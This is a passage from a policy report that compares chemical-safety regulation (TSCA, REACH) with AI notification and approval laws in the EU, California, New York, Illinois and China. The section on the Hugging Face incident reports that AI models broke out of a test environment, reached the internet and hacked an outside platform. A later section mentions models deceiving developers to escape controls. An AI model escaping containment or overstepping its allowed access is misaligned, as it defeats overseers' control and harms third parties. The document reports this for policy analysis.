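The amendment changed the default only for new chemicals. A chemical already on the market stays there while EPA evaluates it and writes a rule, even if the agency misses every deadline. EPA finished its risk evaluation of 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in August 2020. A final rule was due within two years, but EPA did not propose one until August 2024 and had not finished it by the end of June 2026. During the same period, EPA kept new chemicals waiting whether or not they were dangerous.

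The effects of notification and pre-approval depend heavily on staffing. As a simplified example, suppose an authority receives 700 files a year and can properly assess only 185. If companies may release a product unless the authority objects, the other 515 go on sale without a proper assessment. If they must wait for approval, those 515 join a queue that grows until companies file fewer notices, the authority hires more people, or officials review files more quickly.

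The burden of proof determines whether officials can get through the products awaiting review. If they need only find that a product may be risky, they can attach standard precautions to most products without settling how dangerous each one is. This seems to partly explain EPA's restriction rate. If officials have to prove that harm is probable, they need evidence they may not have the staff to collect. Without it, they must either clear a product they know little about or hold it back on weak legal grounds.

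An AI authority would receive far fewer files, but each frontier model would need much more work from people with scarce skills. A wait of 500 days would also be longer than most models stay at the frontier, so developers would press hard for a deadline after which the authority's silence would again count as consent to release.

### The 2026 proposals

In early 2026, Republicans in both chambers of Congress published drafts that would change TSCA again. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, dates the House draft to 15 January and the Senate draft to 26 February. The House draft covers much of the law, while the Senate draft focuses on new chemicals.

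The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would raise EPA's burden. To find a risk, EPA would have to conclude that it was "more likely than not" to occur, and when evaluating a new chemical it would generally consider only the uses that the company had named. The draft would also change "or" back to "and" in the section on orders, so a lack of information alone would no longer justify an order. EPA could also choose whether to issue orders that it now must issue.

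On a plain reading, a "more likely than not" standard would prevent EPA from acting on a 20% chance of serious harm. In the earlier example, testing the AI model was clearly worthwhile even though it had only a 10% chance of being dangerous. The standard's wording is awkward because risk already implies probability, and a court might interpret it more narrowly.

The House draft would not restore the rule that EPA's silence counts as consent. If EPA missed a deadline, it would have to explain why in writing. But the draft would let EPA exempt a chemical that an authority in another developed country had approved for the same use. EPA would have to presume that this use was safe unless evidence showed otherwise. It is unclear whether registration under REACH would count as approval, since ECHA registers chemicals without approving them.

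The Senate draft would sort new chemicals into four tiers so that familiar ones could be reviewed faster, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"*. Companies could also get a quicker review by paying EPA-accredited assessors to certify a submission in advance. A separate "stewardship pathway" would limit the review to a chemical's intended uses if the manufacturer assessed safety itself and accepted enforceable duties along its supply chain.

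Freedhoff objected that the Senate draft, too, would require EPA to find risk "more likely than not", which could be difficult without the data EPA was trying to obtain. This would bring back something like the testing catch for new chemicals. Freedhoff also found it unclear whether a chemical could go on sale if the review period expired before EPA had finished. Bergeson & Campbell saw no way for this to happen, except possibly through the stewardship pathway. The firm had an interest in the matter, since Engler had testified for reform on behalf of an industry coalition.

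By the end of June nobody had formally introduced either draft. Congress postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached, and in September it extended EPA's power to collect fees from companies, but only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes. The fees provide roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme's funding, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). If they lapse and Congress does not replace the money, EPA will have even fewer people to make the findings that every new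 chemical now needs.

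## What counts, surveys and patents show about innovation

Chemical companies complain that EPA's long reviews keep new products off the market, and opponents of AI licensing predict that it would do the same to AI models. The claim is hard to test because innovation is hard to measure. Researchers have counted new chemicals, surveyed companies and analysed patents, and their results depend partly on which method they used.

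### Counting new chemicals

Before REACH, European companies had to test a new chemical before selling it and American companies did not, so comparing the two seems a fair way to test how such a requirement affects innovation. Fleischer and colleagues compared them, along with Japan, in 2000, and *European chemicals regulation and its effect on innovation* (Nordbeck and Faust, 2002) describes the results. American companies seemed to get more profit and more patents from their research spending, but Fleischer and colleagues could not show statistically that regulation was the reason. The number of innovations that companies described in their annual reports did not differ significantly. The number of new chemicals notified differed clearly, averaging 425 a year in the United States, 154 in Japan and 143 in the EU. Fleischer considered this the decisive measure, and the team recommended that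 Europe adopt the American system.

The averages don't show that the gap narrowed over time. European companies notified barely more than a dozen new chemicals a year at first, but more than 300 a year from 1996. The American count peaked at about 1,000 in 1988 and then declined, and by 1999 it was close to the European one. Europe did not relax its testing rules over this period, and it tightened them in 1992, so something other than testing probably explains much of the early gap. One possible explanation is that Europe's list of old chemicals exempt from notification had more than 100,000 entries, compared with about 62,000 in the United States, so a European company was more likely to find what it needed on the list.

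The two systems also counted different things. American companies had to notify more kinds of polymer, so Fleischer and colleagues cut the American figures by a flat 25%. Without that cut, the American average would have been about 567. Volume thresholds, however, raise the European count relative to the American one. Europe required a short notification starting at 10 kilograms a year, and about 30% of its new chemicals sold less than a tonne. American companies can often request an exemption instead of filing a full notice. GAO reports that EPA received 2,573 exemption requests between the 2016 amendment and November 2024, almost as many as the 2,623 notices. American notice counts therefore leave out many products, some of which would have appeared in a European count.

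The US EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979, or nearly 1,100 a year, but only about half of all notices have typically led to production. Fleischer's figures are low enough that they probably cover only chemicals that companies went on to make or import. Comparing all American notices with European ones would roughly double the apparent American lead.

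Cordes reported a more dramatic version of the argument from the European industry, which complained that companies were registering just 200 new substances a year, compared with around 2,000 a year in the 1970s. But Europe had no notification scheme until 1981, so the 1970s figure must come from another kind of estimate.

Even with a perfect count, researchers would be treating every new chemical as progress. European authorities classified about 70% of the new chemicals as dangerous in some way, most often as irritants or harmful to the environment. Nordbeck and Faust object that a law meant to discourage hazardous products will look like a failure if researchers count those products as innovations. The counts do not establish that compulsory testing reduced useful innovation in Europe.

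### The advantage of being old

The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that strict rules for new products and light rules for old ones lead companies to stay with the old ones. Staudt and colleagues interviewed experts and studied German chemical companies in the early 1990s. They found that companies had shifted effort from inventing new chemicals to finding new uses for exempt ones, and had sometimes moved research abroad. They also stressed that regulation was one of many causes and usually not the main one.

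The cost of testing shows why a company might do this. The European Commission put the average cost of the base set of tests at €85,000. If a company sells one tonne of a new solvent in the first year, that comes to €85 per kilogram sold, but at 100 tonnes it is less than €1. An old solvent needs no new tests at any volume, even if it is more toxic. The rule therefore discourages safer substitutes most when they start in a small market, as many new products do.

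The United States had the same imbalance even though it didn't make tests compulsory, because only new chemicals needed review. Tightening that review in 2016 probably worsened the imbalance, since EPA has been slow to deal with older chemicals.

The European Commission used the imbalance between the requirements for old and new chemicals as an argument for REACH. A legislature can reduce such an imbalance by requiring more of old products or less of new ones. The Commission's original plan did both, extending registration to old chemicals and raising the threshold for the base set of test data from one tonne to ten. Nordbeck and Faust warned that about 90% of new chemicals would fall below the higher threshold.

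An AI law could create the same problem if it covered only models released after a certain date. A developer could keep selling an older model that is easy to misuse while its better-protected successor waited for review. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but lawmakers could easily avoid it by letting safety fixes through quickly and applying the rules to models already on sale.

### What companies said about REACH

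The most detailed survey evidence is in the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by outside consultants. They telephoned 13,254 companies and completed 1,076 interviews, a response rate of 8%. Another 566 companies answered an online questionnaire. ECHA's survey of small companies got replies from 143 of 667, or 21%. With so few answers, the results depend partly on who chose to reply. Companies with a grievance may have been keener to take part, while the smallest companies, which the consultants found especially hard to reach, may have had the worst problems.

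The study's most reliable figures are for compliance costs. Companies spent an estimated €459 million registering 2,998 substances for the 2013 deadline, or about €153,000 per substance, which was within the range the Commission had predicted. For 2018, the consultants expected companies to spend €228 million on substances of 1 to 10 tonnes a year, less than the original estimate of €295 million. They thought substances of 10 to 100 tonnes could cost as much as €1,136 million, almost double the original estimate, if authorities were slow to accept computer predictions and data from similar substances.

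In the telephone survey, 26% of companies said REACH had led them to do more research and development, but only 8% said so in the online survey. The consultants could not explain the difference. Nearly half of the online respondents had moved research staff or money to compliance work, though few had moved more than half of these resources. Of 196 companies, 54% reported no change in the time needed to bring products to market, 18% reported a delay of less than six months and 17% reported a longer delay.

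More research does not necessarily mean more innovation, since a company may be spending the money only to replace an ingredient it can no longer buy. Many companies said this had happened. The consultants later asked 83 respondents whether REACH had created any business opportunities. Of the 28 that replied, six gave an example, such as a new flame retardant to replace one that REACH had targeted.

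Small companies seem to have fared worse. When authorities announced that they intended to restrict a substance, 17% of small and medium-sized companies withdrew it, compared with 5% of large ones. REACH also has a research exemption, which lets a company develop a product or process without first registering the substance. Large companies filed 82% of the notifications under it between 2008 and 2014, while small and very small companies together filed about 4%. The exemption did little to relieve the smallest companies, but it wasn't necessarily unfair, because large companies may do more of this kind of research.

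Some of the most alarming figures were forecasts. PCI's *Survey Shows REACH to Have Significant Impact on SMEs* reports that 60% of 65 small paint and coatings makers expected to lose up to ten raw materials before the 2018 deadline. In the Commission's study, most companies that had already lost a supplier had found another supplier or substance. But the consultants thought this could become harder after 2018, when fewer companies would register each substance.

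These surveys leave out the benefits to the public, which are much less well documented than the costs. In a later review, the European Commission cited an estimate that REACH could bring up to €50 billion in long-term benefits over 25 years, but added that nobody had since quantified the overall benefits to health and the environment.

### Delay in the United States after 2016

American companies filed far fewer notices after Congress made EPA's approval a condition of sale:

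| Period | New chemical notices a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | 568–659 | EPA |
| 2017–2018 | About 336 | American Chemistry Council |
| 2019 | About half the 2018 rate | American Chemistry Council |
| 2024 | 192 | GAO |

The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023). The council is the main trade association of American chemical makers, but its figures help to show that EPA's slowness does not fully explain the drop in notices. In October 2018 EPA raised its fee from $2,500 to $16,000 for large companies. Belton's *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* reports that the fee for smaller companies rose from $200 to $2,800. Notices dropped in 2019, immediately after the increase, and some companies may have hurried to file in 2018 to avoid the new fee. But the higher fee cannot explain the drop of almost half that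 came before it.

A smaller share of notices also led to production, at least at first. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* found that by May 2018 companies had started making only 22% of the chemicals notified after the amendment, compared with the usual half. The companies had had less than two years to get through review and start production, so they may have started making some of the other chemicals later.

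Trade associations have surveyed chemical companies about what they did while waiting for EPA reviews. In the American Chemistry Council's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Stifling U.S. Innovation*, 70% of respondents said difficulties with EPA had led them to introduce new chemicals outside the United States. These respondents accounted for nearly a fifth of American chemical sales. SOCMA, which represents makers of specialty chemicals, published a survey in August 2026. According to Chemical Processing's *SOCMA Survey Links TSCA Review Delays to U.S. Manufacturing Decisions*, more than 60% of respondents reported reviews of over a year. Of the companies that had experienced delays, 82% said they had lost business and 70% had cancelled projects. Neither source gives the number of respondents.

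Both associations were campaigning for faster reviews, and their members knew how their answers would be used. The claim about long reviews is still believable, because by the American Chemistry Council's count, 307 of the 446 cases pending in early 2026 had lasted at least a year. The cancelled projects are harder to judge. Companies drop many projects for commercial reasons, and a survey cannot establish which of them would have succeeded or been safe. Even GAO, which interviewed 19 manufacturers selected at random from recent notices, warned that their views did not represent the industry.

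Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The American Chemistry Council's later poll, *New Survey Finds Dramatic Rise in Regulations Undercuts American Manufacturing*, covered government delays of all kinds. It found that 65% of companies had suffered from such delays, but only 12% had decided against expanding in the United States because of the regulatory climate.

Most worryingly, PCI's *Specialty Chemical Manufacturers Call for Changes to TSCA Reviews* (2026) reports that nearly half of SOCMA's respondents thought review delays were slowing alternatives to PFAS and other advanced chemicals. If they are right, a review meant to protect people is prolonging the use of some of the chemicals that regulators most want to replace.

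### Whether rules produce safer substitutes

Nicholas Ashford of MIT argued that strict regulation can stimulate innovation, because companies invent substitutes when they can no longer rely on an old product. The economist Michael Porter later popularized a related argument, the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Most of the chemical evidence concerns bans, restrictions and official lists of hazardous substances. We can therefore learn more from it about the direction of innovation than about the effect of making companies wait before a sale.

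Patents offer some support for the view that strict laws encourage innovation. In *Driving Innovation*, a report for the Center for International Environmental Law, Tuncak found that patents for products without phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, rose sharply as European rules on phthalates tightened. The American Chemistry Council disagreed, citing a 2012 report for the European Commission as evidence that regulation stifles innovation, according to Toxic-Free Future's *Laws on toxic chemicals spur innovation*.

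Phthalates are a selected case, and it is unclear what caused what. Governments are more willing to restrict a chemical when substitutes already seem likely to be available, and customer worries may lead companies to look for substitutes whether or not a law is coming. Patents could then rise alongside regulation without regulation being the main cause.

Doria (2010), in *Innovation and Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, linked 986 European restrictions to fields of technology and tracked patent applications in Germany from 1990 to 2006. Applications generally rose in fields with more restrictions, but the leading applicants filed fewer and small ones filed more. Inventors also turned from new substances towards new mixtures and processes. Applications for dyes, which depend on new substances, fell sharply, while those for paints and coatings kept growing. Doria acknowledges that governments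 may restrict a technology only once it is old and well understood, in which case newer technologies might have replaced it anyway.

More recent studies use comparison groups. *Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) compares changes in European patents affected by the REACH list of substances of very high concern with changes in other European patents from 1990 to 2016. After listing, the affected patents became more novel and the chemicals in them less toxic. *Risk, precaution, and regulation in chemical search and innovation* attributes a 23% increase in new compounds per patent to REACH. These results suggest that regulation does not simply stop invention, although a patented compound may never reach the market.

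A ban can also lead to a substitute that is just as harmful. In *Rethinking Directed Technical Change*, Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) studied the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty that banned or severely restricted 12 long-lasting pollutants from 2004. They used software to predict the toxicity of chemicals in more than 90,000 patents for possible substitutes. Patents containing chemicals with similar toxicity and persistence rose by about 150% relative to a comparison group. The starting number averaged only 1.83 a year, and predicted toxicity can be wrong. The result is compatible with Biggi's earlier one, because patents can become less toxic on average while the number of harmful substitutes grows.

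The Commission's consultants found a likely reason. Customers often demanded that suppliers remove a substance because it was on an official list, without analysing the hazards of its replacement. Among companies with a listed substance, 30% began looking for alternative formulations of existing substances, but only 9% started to develop new ones. Rules that name particular products can therefore encourage companies to focus more on avoiding those products than on reducing hazards. A test that every new product must pass is better suited to catching a hazardous substitute, if it covers the relevant hazard.

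ECHA also surveyed industry associations and more than 80 companies. *Restriction and authorisation found to drive replacement of harmful chemicals* (2020) reports that 19% named restriction as their main reason for replacing hazardous chemicals and 15% named authorisation. Many of the companies were already subject to one of these procedures, so the shares would probably be lower among companies in general. ECHA adds that companies saw little financial gain in switching to safer alternatives, which contradicts the more optimistic versions of the Porter hypothesis.

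### What a delay would cost in AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that waiting for approval can kill people. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The paper also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often stays in use. Castro makes a similar comparison in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, citing safety reviews of new aircraft that last five to nine years.

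These are poor estimates of how long an AI review would take. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials before the FDA makes its decision. It is more useful to compare the length of a review with the life of a model. If a model's life is 10 to 15 months, a four-week review would take up 6–9% of it, and a 90-day review 20–30%.

The developer may not lose all of that time. In the earlier example of a model due for sale on 1 June, a 90-day review that began on 3 March would not delay the release if officials met the deadline and the model did not have to change. During any delay, users would still have the previous model, unlike a patient with no other treatment. If every release came four weeks late, the public would stay four weeks behind rather than fall further behind each time. With each release, users would therefore lose roughly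 four weeks of the new model's improvements over the previous one. That loss could still be large when models improve quickly, and nobody has measured it.

Open-ended delay is harder to defend. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that when Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks in 2026, nobody knew what would make it safe enough to return. Cato opposes FDA-style approval, but argues that even this would be more predictable than the informal American process. The Commission's consultants heard a similar complaint about REACH, where a substance could stay on the list for years before a decision, discouraging investors.

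Critics also expect approval to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delayed release. Small companies did report more trouble complying with REACH, which partly supports this. Supporters of approval can reply that a threshold based on computing power would exempt small AI developers, because only large companies can afford to train frontier models. This seems right for most start-ups, but a challenger about to cross the threshold would face new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. Doria's finding that small applicants gained ground in heavily restricted fields offers little reassurance, because restrictions on old products hurt the companies that already sell them, while requiring approval for new products may protect those companies.

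Supporters can also argue that official approval would make customers more willing to adopt AI, since few customers can test a model for dangerous capabilities themselves. There is little evidence for this from chemicals regulation. Some makers of consumer goods told the Commission's consultants that they used REACH to present their products as safer than those of foreign competitors, but few companies in the surveys could name any business they had gained. For AI, both this argument and the claim that approval would entrench the largest developers are still conjecture.

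## How AI notification and registration laws have worked

The AI laws now in force in Europe and the United States require developers of frontier models to notify an authority, publish documents about their safety practices, or both, but not to wait for official approval. China also calls its system filing, but in practice a company needs approval before it can launch. The record so far is short because the European Union's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

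### Two American ideas from 2023

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry and national defence, to require reports from companies on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reports to the Commerce Department had to cover the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government kept the companies' reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from them. The federal framework that replaced the order in June 2026 is voluntary (Liu 2026).

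In July 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Tino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models. Congress did not create one. McKernon and colleagues later developed a more detailed design. Hadfield has since advised on California's latest recommendations, which call for much more than a registry.

### The European Union's notification rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the class.

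A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the duty can arise before training has finished. A company that commits to a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, already knows that the model will qualify, and its notice may reach the Commission months before there is a finished model to test. The developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn early which models to watch but not what those models can do. The developer may also argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

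Evidence of danger comes from the developer's separate duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which tests to run. Companies can sign a July 2025 Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply, or they can show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

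Signatories must send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. The report covers the model's capabilities, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Every report must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This makes it the closest AI equivalent of a REACH dossier, except that the company chooses the tests for each risk. The Code asks for evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities, so the company in the electricity grid example would find it hard to justify relying on one short cyber test without tools.

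The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. Officials may therefore receive the full report three weeks after release, and the Act does not require the company to wait for them to read it before releasing the model.

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. It has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that in serious cases the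 office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Four months of enforcement is too short to judge how the AI Office will use these powers. The notices and full model reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't count the late or incomplete ones the way German auditors did for chemical dossiers. Staffing is one reason to doubt that officials will study them closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

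### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government checks their claims.

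The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, it defines a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. Large developers have two main duties to the public:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. DLA Piper (2025) lists among its required topics the protection of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it gets around oversight.
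- They must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, with a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The report is due at or before deployment, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

SB 53 sets no mandatory tests and no maximum level of risk for a model. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after the company has released a model under it.

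According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every quarter unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature originally planned to make the internal-use assessments public, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

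Companies may redact trade secrets from the public documents, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore violate the law by lying about a test, but not by failing to run one that its framework never promised.

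New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version that the legislature passed because it required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor's amendments removed that requirement and brought the text close to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies the main remaining differences. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, lets its regulator write further rules, and has a registration programme. The programme collects corporate information, so it registers developers rather than models.

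Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires this. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law's first duties take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and unclear standards. The auditors will check whether developers keep their own safety commitments, so a company whose safety framework omits attacks on electricity grids can pass the audit without having tested for them.

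| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Much the same |
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new model, by deployment | Much the same | Much the same |
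| Sent to officials | Incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents within 72 hours; corporate details | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and international rules up to June 2026. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law match what the industry was already doing.

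### California's first year

California has not published figures on the filings it has received. The Office of Emergency Services is due to issue anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. Because the law covers so few developers, the office may have to omit much of the detail to keep them anonymous. For now, the public record consists of documents that companies publish themselves and cases where somebody found a problem.

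The best-documented complaint concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promised to assess each new model for the same four risks as the European Code and to give it a tier from one to three on each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without giving the promised tiers in any of the system cards, the documents that describe each model and its tests. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that this broke SB 53 at least three times.

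OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed that risk without publishing the result or never assessed it. No court or regulator has ruled on the allegation.

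German auditors looked for this kind of missing result in chemical dossiers, and a small nonprofit could find this one by comparing two public documents. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected that SB 53 had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law leads to disclosure of intentions but needs to produce verified compliance. The Midas complaint supports both criticisms, but it also shows that outsiders can check published promises.

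The penalty is small for companies of this size. Three violations would cost at most $3 million. For a developer just large enough to be covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of that revenue. The European maximum penalty for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI disclosed that it had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, meaning that the model could carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. But OpenAI was using that framework before SB 53 existed, so the rating is weak evidence that the law led OpenAI to disclose the capability. SB 53 also gave California no power to block the model's release once the rating was known.

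### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This seems to be the kind of incident a reporting law should bring to officials' attention. California's legislature found that incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in frontier models (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

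Yet the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Amendments in September 2025 limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

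A rule that requires reports only after injuries will leave out the near misses that give the most useful warning. TSCA's duty to report substantial risks, by contrast, can apply before anyone has been exposed. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a model that escaped from a test and did little damage.

Officials had to use other powers. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can obtain internal records that no filing would contain, but this one came more than a month after the public learned of the incident.

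In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI may have really changed its mind, or it may want competitors to follow the same rules.

There seems to be no public case in California or Europe of officials first learning of a dangerous capability from a mandatory filing. It could still have happened, because California's quarterly summaries and the European model reports are confidential, and an official who found something alarming in one might deal with it privately.

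### Two readings of the first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. They argue that acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. A law that makes companies document their practices gives later lawmakers evidence to use. Many of the law's effects depend on decisions that California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also says that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives filings under the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which submits them.

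The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also favours mandated transparency. It calls this the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator update the list, which New York's law comes closer to allowing.

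California's government now wants more than transparency. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

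California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). One creates a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises private bodies, called independent verification organisations, as auditors. The other requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

### China's filing system

China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Chinese law normally distinguishes it from a licence. In practice, the company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials there review the file and test the model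 with their own questions, then pass the application to the national office. Companies treat a place on the regulator's published list as permission to launch. Baidu, for instance, opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after it received clearance.

The technical standard China issued in 2024 is much more specific than anything in the European Code or SB 53. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tests the model on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

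By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services, so a large government can make hundreds of AI products pass tests before launch. But most of the tests concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. A model could pass them all and still be very good at attacking electricity grids. The rules also leave out models that a company uses internally or for research without offering them to the Chinese public. The published list contains the services that passed, without their scores or the number that failed, so it can't show how many problems the tests found.

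### The four settings in each law

| Law | What the company files | New evidence | Default | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
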